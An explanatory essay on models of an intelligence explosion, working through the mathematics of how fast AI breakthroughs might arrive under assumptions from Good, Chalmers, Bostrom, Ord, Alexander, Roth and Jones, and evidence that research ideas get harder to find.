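# How fast breakthroughs arrive in models of an intelligence explosion

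## The idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI research so effectively that the research produces even better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish. The existing arguments and mathematical models all rest on assumptions about how often breakthroughs arrive, how much each one adds, and how much harder the next one is. A breakthrough here is a discrete advance in AI research that makes AI systems more capable or efficient, and the arrival rate is the number of breakthroughs per unit of calendar time. Accounts differ on how large an advance must be to count as a breakthrough.

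The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

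Good's argument skips a step, because a machine that can design a better machine may still find each design harder than the last. Suppose each machine is twice as good a designer as its predecessor, but each improvement is three times as hard to find as the one before. Each machine then takes 50% longer than its predecessor to find the next improvement, so progress slows even though the machines keep getting better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Good by name, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the others grow.

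### Proportionality and resistance

The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in Good's argument with an explicit assumption. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts with the first system more intelligent than any human and considers the margin by which it exceeds its creator. If each system can build a successor that is better by at least that margin, enough rounds lead to superintelligence, which he describes as being as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The induction works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says it is the most crucial assumption in the argument.

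The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers gives a contrary case, in which a 10 per cent increase yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains compound to no more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow.

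He also allows that intelligence may have an upper limit, or that more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He replies that the thesis need not hold for all systems or for infinitely many steps, and that a hundred steps within one class of systems might be enough. This is a fair answer to the concern about ultimate limits, but a much weaker one to the concern that returns might start diminishing at the second step.

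The thesis also sets no timescale, so someone could accept every step of the induction and still think that each generation takes twenty years. Chalmers bases his claim about speed on a separate premise, that these systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, and he allows "soon after" to mean "within decades".

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, brought time into the account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives his equation as

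rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance,

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the resistance of the problem to that effort. At first the effort comes from people. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself.

The reading-group notes illustrate how far off a crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its own staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches. The staff save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the company makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is a feedback loop too small for anyone to notice.

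If we assume for simplicity that the system supplies all the effort after the crossover, so that O equals I, growth depends only on the resistance, R. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear, as *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017) showed with a slightly more general version of the equation. Benthall was wrong to add that Bostrom does not mention rising resistance, though this mistake does not affect the mathematical result. Bostrom finds diminishing returns in several routes to higher intelligence, and he thought a fairly fast transition was possible even with slightly rising resistance.

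Resistance might also fall, and Bostrom had a reason for taking this seriously, which *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* restates. If a fixed team on a constant budget doubles its system's capability at regular intervals, say every 18 months, the gain per month keeps growing while the effort stays constant, so resistance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Suppose the system then starts contributing to the work. Once it contributes as much as the team does, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and in the model intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after that point.

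The calculation's weak point is its assumption of a constant budget. If the team was growing during those regular doublings, resistance fell by less than calculated, or did not fall at all. More generally, the reading-group notes describe the ratio as true by definition, so it cannot be used to predict the speed of progress without estimates of both its numerator and denominator.

### Four quantities

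Any account of an intelligence explosion must set four quantities, explicitly or implicitly: the work one breakthrough takes, the gain it brings, the speed of research, and the delay before anyone can use the gain. Chalmers's thesis constrains only the gain. Bostrom's recalcitrance combines the work and the gain into a single number, and his equation has no delay, so an improvement adds to optimisation power immediately.

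An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities fit together. Suppose a breakthrough takes 12 researcher-years of work. A laboratory with the equivalent of 24 researchers finishes it in six months, then needs three more to train a new system and put it to use, so improvements arrive nine months apart. Suppose the new system doubles the speed of research. If the next breakthrough is equally hard, it takes three months of work and three of delay, so the arrival rate rises by only half even though research is twice as fast. If the next breakthrough needs twice the work, the interval is nine months again, despite the faster research. The following sections examine these quantities, starting with the chain in which each breakthrough speeds up the next.

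### Linear, exponential and finite-time growth

Modellers usually replace the separate breakthroughs with a smooth curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the common form as

dA/dt = k × A^p,

where A measures the capability of AI systems, k sets the initial pace, and p says how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. With p = 0 it does not feed in at all, and growth is linear. With p = 1 improvement is proportional to capability, and growth is exponential. With any p above 1 the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The table starts each curve at 1 with k = 0.2 per year.

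| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Finite-time (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 4.9 | 1.98 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The three curves differ in how long they take to double. The linear curve takes 5 years to double and then 10 years to double again. The exponential curve doubles every 3.5 years. The finite-time curve doubles in 2.5 years, then in 1.25, then in about seven months. After one year, though, they have reached 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25, which would be hard to tell apart when measuring a real process with ordinary error.

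Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time does not have to be fast, either. If p is 1.1 instead of 2 and the starting pace is the same, the singularity comes in year 50 instead of year 5.

Growth faster than exponential also does not always end in a singularity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × log A, where the percentage growth rate rises without limit, yet A is finite at every date. This is because the time needed for each small step upward does not shrink fast enough for an infinite climb to finish in a finite time, as it does when dA/dt = A². Ord regards such cases as a narrow class under the equation above, but argues that the class widens once a model includes the time needed to go round the loop.

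Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Exponential growth on the original scale is only linear growth on a logarithmic one, so two people using different scales can disagree about whether progress in the same systems is accelerating. This is one reason many recent models track computing costs, which have natural units, rather than intelligence itself.

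A model must fail at the point where it predicts an infinite value. Chalmers points out that physical law rules out unlimited growth in speed and intelligence, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The researcher David Roodman, who fitted a curve with a singularity to the history of world output, said of an actual explosion, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big" (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

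A model of this kind can still be useful, since a curve that fits for only a short time may fit over a very wide range of capability. In the table, the finite-time curve has already multiplied capability fifty-fold when about five weeks remain. The practical implications depend on the level at which some limit takes over, and the equation alone does not determine whether that is three times the starting capability or three million times.

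### Recursive self-improvement

Writers often treat "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. In its broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research that makes their successors better, whether or not progress accelerates. Ord uses this broad sense and includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, where a system modifies its own files, where it builds an entirely new system, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

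Others use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something much stronger. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes in his survey, reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity gets a compounding boost. Two economists who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* note, in a piece for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that some people use the term only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

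Recursive self-improvement began years ago on the broad meaning, but has not begun on the strong one. Ord's examples of the broad kind include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022 and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems. Full autonomy would not determine whether progress speeds up, because each advance could still be harder than the last in a laboratory run entirely by machines, while progress could be accelerating in a laboratory with humans in it.

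Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term in their technical work and ask whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. Their test uses an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. Growth accelerates if a one per cent rise in the level of the technology raises the pace of improvement by more than one per cent, counting every path through which it helps. That elasticity is p in the simple equation above, so the threshold is p = 1. They keep the phrase "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The more common meaning is broader and covers progress that keeps accelerating, and Benthall was willing to apply the phrase even to exponential growth.

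### Better software and more chips

AI developers can improve the software or run it on more chips. These two kinds of growth have very different maximum speeds, and holding computing power fixed separates them.

The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues offer one simple gauge, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They note that a fuller account would also consider what the models can do in practice and how far the gains depend on the scale of training.

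More efficient algorithms feed back into research because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord writes the quantity of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency. If a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and a better algorithm halves the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run 20,000, who then look for the next improvement. This loop accelerates if the added labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Much of the literature sums up this balance in a single returns parameter, r.

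According to Cunningham's survey, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this scenario a software intelligence explosion, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett call it a software-only singularity and specify that it takes place "on a fixed stock of compute". Ord says that a model which includes only efficiency gains describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, since the number of researchers multiplies but none of them becomes cleverer. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

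The company could also have reached 20,000 researchers by buying twice as many chips. That approach requires factories, power supplies and finance, and it has its own feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and some of that output pays for more chips. This kind of growth could go much further than software improvements alone, but construction takes time, so scenarios of sudden growth are mostly about software.

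In most of the models discussed in the following sections, modellers hold hardware fixed to isolate whether software improvement can sustain itself, not because they expect chip production to stop. This assumption can make progress look too slow, because it leaves out the growth that more chips would bring. It can also make progress look too fast if a model counts chips only as a place to run AI researchers and leaves out the experiments that need the same chips.

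## A chain in which each breakthrough speeds up the next

When each breakthrough makes an AI faster, the next one takes less time, and the outcome depends on how quickly the intervals between breakthroughs shrink. A small change in the assumed rate can determine whether the process reaches infinity within four months or never does.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an early chain of this kind. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones that ran from a general theory of problem solving to machines far more capable than any single human, and he expected self-improving AI at some point between 1991 and 2045. Ord retells the chain in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computing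 speed takes two years. The AI systems run on the new computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings fit into the first four years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used the same series in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). His version starts when AI systems reach human level. Each doubling takes two years of work as the AI systems experience it, but less calendar time than the one before, because the systems keep getting faster.

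The speed of the computers multiplied by the time left is always the same. At the start the speed is 1 and four years remain, after one doubling the speed is 2 and two years remain, and after two doublings the speed is 4 and one year remains. At each doubling, therefore,

speed = 4 ÷ (4 − years elapsed),

which is the finite-time curve with p = 2 from the previous section. Nearly all of the growth comes at the very end. After twenty doublings the computers are about a million times as fast as at the start, two minutes remain, and the next doubling takes one minute. No factory could turn out a new generation of chips in a minute, so some minimum delay would break the series well before then.

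Without feedback, twenty doublings at two years each would take forty years. Feedback shortens this to four years, but it is no reason to think that twenty doublings are possible or that the twentieth would take no more work than the first. Ord points out that actual doublings of computing speed have needed more and more labour and capital.

### Forty breakthroughs a year

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander told a similar story about breakthroughs instead of doublings. He imagined an AI as clever as Einstein, whom he credited with one revolutionary discovery every five years. On a supercomputer two hundred times as fast, this AI would make a discovery about every nine days, or forty a year. Alexander then supposed that an AI starting at this rate works on AI itself, and that each breakthrough makes it 10 per cent faster.

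The AI starts on 1 January. Its first breakthrough comes on about 10 January, its second on 18 January and its third on 25 January. By 20 March it makes one a day, and late on the night of 29 March it makes one every second.

The early dates are right and the last one is too early. Forty breakthroughs a year means a first interval of 365 ÷ 40 = 9.125 days. An AI that is 10 per cent faster needs the old time divided by 1.1, so the intervals are 9.125 days, 8.30 days, 7.54 days and so on. They form a geometric series whose sum is

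9.125 ÷ (1 − 1/1.1) = 9.125 × 11 ≈ 100.4 days,

which ends on 11 April, or on 10 April in a leap year. Alexander may have cut each interval by 10 per cent instead, which is slightly more than a 10 per cent gain in speed allows. That series adds up to 9.125 × 10 = 91.25 days and ends on 2 April. The table shows how long a breakthrough takes on each date under both calculations, in a year that is not a leap year.

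| Date | Alexander's figure | Speed rises by 10 per cent | Interval falls by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 7 days | 6.9 days | 6.7 days |
| 1 March | 3 days | 3.9 days | 3.5 days |
| 20 March | 1 day | 2.2 days | 1.4 days |
| End of 29 March | 1 second | 1.2 days | 8 hours |
| Series ends | none given | 11 April | 2 April |

The mistake is a matter of days and does no harm to Alexander's argument. His description of the curve matters more. He calls the feedback loop exponential, and in the same sentence says that it becomes "blindingly fast as it approaches an asymptote". The asymptote makes the curve a finite-time singularity instead. The AI's speed is exponential in the number of breakthroughs, since after n of them it is 1.1 to the power n. Measured against the calendar, it follows the same kind of curve as Solomonoff's computers:

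speed ≈ 100 ÷ (100 − days elapsed).

The time left is always eleven times the current interval. The interval falls below one second after 143 breakthroughs, or after 129 if each interval is 10 per cent shorter than the last. At that point, only about ten seconds remain.

Those 143 breakthroughs make the AI about 800,000 times as fast as it was in January. An AI that never used its own discoveries, and so kept working at its original speed, would also have made 143 breakthroughs, in a little over three and a half years. The feedback shortens that to a hundred days, which is a large effect but far less than 800,000-fold. Most of the dramatic result comes from assuming that 143 improvements of 10 per cent each are available, and that each takes nine days of work at the original speed.

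If the breakthroughs ran out after twenty, the AI would reach 6.7 times its starting speed after 85 days and then get no faster. Until then, its progress would be identical to that of an AI whose speed was heading for infinity.

### Fixed gains and percentage gains

Each of Alexander's breakthroughs adds 10 per cent of the AI's current speed, so later breakthroughs add more than earlier ones. The first adds a tenth of the original speed, and the fiftieth adds more than ten times the original speed. If every breakthrough instead added a tenth of the original speed, the first two intervals would still be 9.125 and 8.30 days. The third would be 7.60 days instead of 7.54, so an observer could not tell the two rules apart in January.

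The long-run behaviour is entirely different. At the original speed the AI makes forty breakthroughs a year, each worth a tenth of that speed, so its speed grows at a rate of 40 × 0.1 = 4 times its current value per year:

dS/dt = 4S, which gives S = e^(4t),

where S is speed relative to the start and t is time in years. That is exponential growth. After a year the AI is e⁴, or about 55, times as fast (52 times, if one adds up the separate breakthroughs instead of using the smooth curve). On 11 April, when the percentage version reaches infinity, the fixed version has roughly tripled its speed. It does reach one breakthrough a second, but only after about 3.4 years and nearly eight million breakthroughs.

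The fixed version has no end date, and its doubling time stays at about nine weeks. Its 55-fold gain in a year would still be dramatic, and many people would call it an explosion.

There is also a good deal of room between fixed and percentage gains. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Ord describes, asked how quickly successive generations of machines must speed up for Solomonoff's argument to go through. Moravec found that if the speed of each generation rises in proportion to its number (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), there is no singularity. With a first interval of two years, the total time is

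2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...),

which grows without limit, though very slowly: the first million generations take only 29 years. If speed rises with the square of the generation number (1, 4, 9, 16), the total is

2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) ≈ 3.3 years,

and infinitely many generations fit into it. In this second sequence the percentage gains themselves shrink, from 300 per cent to 125 per cent to 78 per cent and eventually to almost nothing. A chain can therefore end in a singularity even though each breakthrough brings a smaller percentage gain than the last. Moravec located the border only just above the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, so two assumptions that look almost the same can fall on opposite sides of it.

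### Roth's model of diminishing returns

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth took up Alexander's example and asked what happens if research has diminishing returns. His model has two parts. Research accumulates at a rate equal to the AI's intelligence I, and intelligence depends on R, the total research done so far (in Bostrom's equation the same letter stood for resistance):

dR/dt = I and I = R^α.

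The exponent α measures the returns to research. With α = 1, doubling accumulated research doubles intelligence, while with α = ½, it takes four times as much research to double intelligence.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives dR/dt = R^α, which has the form of the growth equation in the previous section, with accumulated research in place of capability. For α below 1, dividing both sides by R^α and integrating from a starting value of R = 1 gives

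R^(1−α) = 1 + (1−α)t.

Raising both sides to the power α/(1−α) turns R into I:

I = (1 + (1−α)t)^(α/(1−α)).

When t is large, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, and I is approximately ((1−α)t)^(α/(1−α)). This is a power of t, so I grows polynomially and eventually falls behind every exponential, however slow. In the table, one unit of time is how long the AI would take, at its starting speed, to double its initial research.

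| α | Long-run growth of I | Time until I is 10 | Time until I is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | square root of t | 149 | 1.5 million |
| 1/2 | proportional to t | 18 | 1,998 |
| 2/3 | t² | 6.5 | 92 |
| 0.9 | t⁹ | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| 1 | exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Roth also tried an even more pessimistic rule, in which intelligence is the logarithm of accumulated research. Under this rule, intelligence is still below 17 after a million units of time and would take about 370 billion units to reach 30.

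He concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He added that exponential growth can be slow. Growth of one per cent a year is exponential, and a few dollars in a savings account also grow exponentially without making the depositor rich by retirement.

The mathematics is sound, but calling growth "polynomial" tells us little about how fast it is. In the row for α = 0.9, intelligence grows as the ninth power of time and takes 11.5 units to rise a thousandfold, compared with 6.9 for exponential growth. To anyone living through the process, that difference would matter far less than whether a unit is a month or a decade, which the model doesn't specify. Roth's objection is strong when α is around one half or lower.

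Roth's model also leaves out the case he was criticising. With α = 1, each unit of research adds a fixed amount to intelligence, as in the fixed-gain version of Alexander's example, and growth is exponential for the same reason. But Alexander assumed that each breakthrough multiplies speed by 1.1. If we count research in breakthroughs, this gives I = 1.1^R, which eventually exceeds every power of R. Roth noted in a postscript that any α above 1 produces a singularity, but he treated α = 1 as the optimistic end of the range, and Alexander's assumption is much more optimistic than that.

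### Replies to Roth

Commenters on Roth's post quickly raised this point. One argued that a clever trick more often makes a system 10 per cent more efficient than it adds a fixed unit of efficiency. For example, a programmer might find a way to skip a tenth of the calculations in training a model, which saves a hundred hours on a thousand-hour run. If earlier tricks have already cut the run to a hundred hours, the new one still saves about ten, unless the earlier tricks removed the same calculations.

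Roth accepted this in his reply, calling it "a simple point that I hadn't thought about". He agreed that linear feedback, the α = 1 case, is more plausible if breakthroughs bring multiplicative gains, but he did not say that he now expected an explosion. The point about percentages does not establish that one would occur, because it covers the gain from each trick but not the work needed to find it. If every trick brought a 10 per cent gain but also took 10 per cent more work than the last, total research would grow in step with intelligence, and growth would be exponential again.

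The same reader offered some evidence on returns from the semiconductor industry, whose output has grown exponentially while its research spending has grown exponentially but much more slowly. In Roth's terms this means an α above 1. For example, if chip performance doubled every two years while cumulative research doubled every six, performance would rise as the cube of cumulative research. The reader admitted that it is hard to draw conclusions from the available data on other technologies, because they mostly leave out how much effort went in. The argument also has a gap, because I in Roth's model is the speed of research, and doubling a chip's performance does not necessarily double that speed.

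Another reply accepted diminishing returns and questioned Roth's assumption that there is only one machine. In a standard economic growth model, output is the number of machines multiplied by the level of technology, and the owners can spend the output on research or on more machines. Write K for the number of machines and let technology be R^α as before. If machines and accumulated research grow in step, R is proportional to K, and

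dK/dt is proportional to K × K^α = K^(1+α).

The exponent 1 + α is above 1 for any positive α, so the model has a singularity however sharply returns diminish. When α = 1/3, Roth's single machine needs 1.5 million units of time for a thousandfold gain. In the model with more machines, if the stock of machines starts out growing at 50 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (1/3 × 0.5) = 6 years.

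This reply answers Roth's claim that diminishing returns rule out an explosion, but it implies a slower one. Growth has to wait for construction, and the reader who made the argument thought the explosion would probably take years instead of weeks. The argument therefore gives little support to worries about an AI that transforms itself over a few days. However, Roth was asking whether there is reason to worry about superintelligence now, and an explosion over several years would still be a reason.

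The reader also argued from history that economic growth has sped up over the very long run, so anyone who had insisted that it could never exceed 0.3 per cent a year would have been wrong. But for most of history a larger economy fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which is the same mechanism as building more machines. This history is evidence for an explosion in which the stock of workers grows, and much weaker evidence for one in which the stock is fixed, as with a single self-improving AI.

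Another comment questioned whether returns follow a single rule throughout. Many activities, such as learning an instrument or building a business, have accelerating returns at first and diminishing returns later. An AI could improve itself for a while and then stall. A constant α excludes this by assumption, as does Alexander's constant 10 per cent.

### How the scale of measurement changes the curve

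Another reader complained that Roth never said what scale he used to measure intelligence, and raised the same problem with logarithmic scales that Chalmers had conceded.

Progress in chess can be correctly described as either linear or exponential, and nothing about chess makes one description the proper one. Ord explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength, with some constants added to match an older system. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, and on the usual scale a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 50 points every year, its rating grows linearly. Its odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by 33 per cent a year, and after 24 years they are a thousand times as good as at the start.

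A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, even though that scale turns exponential growth into linear growth. In Solomonoff's series, the base 2 logarithm of computing speed is the number of doublings. That number is 1 at year 2, 2 at year 3 and 3 at year 3.5, and it passes every finite value before year 4. Ord explains that, in general, if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. The choice between the two scales therefore doesn't affect whether or when the model reaches infinity.

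This makes the singularity a more robust idea than "faster than exponential", at least in theory. It is much less useful for interpreting data, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would still be finite at every date. Rising growth rates over a few months therefore don't indicate a singularity unless one assumes a formula for later growth.

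The agreement between scales holds only if each measure grows without limit whenever the other does. Engineers often measure reliability by how much work a machine does between failures. Imagine an AI that fails on 10 per cent of its tasks, and whose failure rate falls by one percentage point each year. At first it completes an average of one failure per 10 tasks. After five years the figure is one per 20 tasks, after nine years one per 100, and after 9.9 years one per 1,000. The number of tasks per failure is

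100 ÷ (10 − years elapsed),

which is the same type of curve as Alexander's and reaches infinity in year 10. All that happens in year 10 is that the AI stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord, who uses this kind of example, borrows a term from physics and calls the result a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from the choice of measure. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole contained an apparent singularity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the coordinates.

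Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, has this problem to some extent. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be worse than a human at learning on the job or at creative work. Computing speed and efficiency have a similar problem. Solomonoff's and Alexander's chains both end in infinite speed, but an infinitely fast AI might still do badly at tasks where it has no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

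Roth's graphs showed I, the speed of research, but another reader of his post argued for plotting R, the accumulated research. The reader thought R was closer to what an AI can actually do, since an AI that knows many things can do many things. R grows faster than I in Roth's model. With α = 1/3, I rises only as the square root of time, but R rises as t^1.5, so it accelerates. R rises as t² with α = 1/2 and as t³ with α = 2/3. On this view, capabilities accelerate under almost any assumption about returns. The border between polynomial and exponential growth is at α = 1 for both quantities.

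Dating the breakthroughs avoids part of the problem, because one can check whether the AI's tenth breakthrough came 60 days after the start without any scale of intelligence. In Alexander's example, the shrinking intervals alone determine when the series ends. But predicting the intervals requires knowing how much work the next breakthrough will take, and both Solomonoff and Alexander assumed that every breakthrough takes the same amount.

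## How much harder each new idea is to find

In most fields later ideas take more work than earlier ones, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Suppose that, as in Alexander's chain, the first breakthrough comes after 9.125 days and each one makes the AI 10 per cent faster, but that each also takes 5 per cent more work than the last. Each interval is then 1.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.955, times as long as the one before, and the intervals add up to

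9.125 ÷ (1 − 1.05/1.1) ≈ 201 days.

The series still ends, but on 20 July instead of 11 April. If each breakthrough takes 10 per cent more work than the last, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, and a breakthrough arrives every nine days for ever. At 15 per cent, each interval is 4.5 per cent longer than the one before, and the hundredth breakthrough arrives after about 46 years.

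| Extra work per breakthrough | Breakthroughs by end of January | By end of February | Hundredth arrives after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 9 | 100 days | series ends after 100 days |
| 5% | 3 | 7 | 199 days | series ends after 201 days |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 2.5 years | one every nine days for ever |
| 15% | 3 | 5 | 46 years | slower and slower |

At the end of January the AI has made three breakthroughs in every row, so the early pace again reveals little.

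Feedback still matters a great deal in the last row. An AI that never got faster would need nearly 200,000 years to make the same hundred breakthroughs. The slowdown is also gentle at first. The AI in the last row makes 23 breakthroughs in its first year and becomes nine times as fast.

### From extra work to the returns parameter

The returns parameter r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the chain, speed represents efficiency, because an AI that needs half the computing power can think twice as fast on the same chips.

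Each breakthrough multiplies the AI's speed by 1.1, so speed doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1 = 7.3 breakthroughs. If each breakthrough takes 5 per cent more work than the last, then once the chain has run for a while the total work done so far also grows by about 5 per cent per breakthrough. It doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05 = 14.2 breakthroughs. One doubling of work therefore brings 14.2 ÷ 7.3 = 1.95 doublings of speed. In general,

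r = ln 1.1 ÷ ln(1 + extra work),

which gives 1.95 for 5 per cent extra work, 1 for 10 per cent and 0.68 for 15 per cent. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Roth's exponent α is the same quantity.

The parameter r also determines how the doubling time changes. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings takes less than twelve weeks in total.

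Even the case with r = 0.7 yields about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. An r below 1 therefore rules out acceleration but still allows a year or so of very fast progress if the first doubling is short enough.

### Jones's equation

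The economist Charles Jones wrote down the standard equation for this problem in 1995, to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of the technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement.
- L is the amount of research labour at work at a given moment.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
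- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that a given team can make in a year falls by a factor of 2^β.

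Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

If humans do the research, L does not depend on A. With β above zero, a team of fixed size then makes smaller and smaller percentage gains, and steady growth requires more and more researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this is

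r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L.

The ratio λ/β is the same r as before, because when research effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort does. Economists can also use this to estimate r quickly by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input.

Now let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labour doubles whenever efficiency does. Writing L = cA, where c is a constant, gives

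growth rate = δ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. In the simple equation dA/dt = k × A^p, the exponent p equals 1 + λ − β. The chain of 10 per cent gains corresponds to λ = 1, with β equal to 0.51, 1 or 1.47 when each breakthrough takes 5, 10 or 15 per cent more work than the last.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic depends on the difference between λ and β and on the starting pace. Suppose efficiency initially grows at 100 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after two years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but this takes four years.

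Ideas get harder to find if β is above zero, but they get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion only if β is above λ. Much of the best-known evidence supports the claim that β is above zero, and people often cite it as evidence that β is above λ.

### Research productivity in other industries

The most influential evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones. They compared the growth of a technology with the research that went into it, for several industries and for the American economy as a whole. They measured research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research effort produces.

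For the whole economy, the output is total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The input is research, and Bloom and his colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that in these data, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15 per cent, so r is about 1.41 ÷ 5.15 = 0.27. Bloom and his colleagues used a slightly different method, assumed that λ is 1, and got about 0.32. At that value, each further 10 per cent gain in productivity takes about 35 per cent more work than the last, which is far too much for an explosion.

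*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites the finding of Bloom and his colleagues that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years during that period, in line with Moore's law, because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold.

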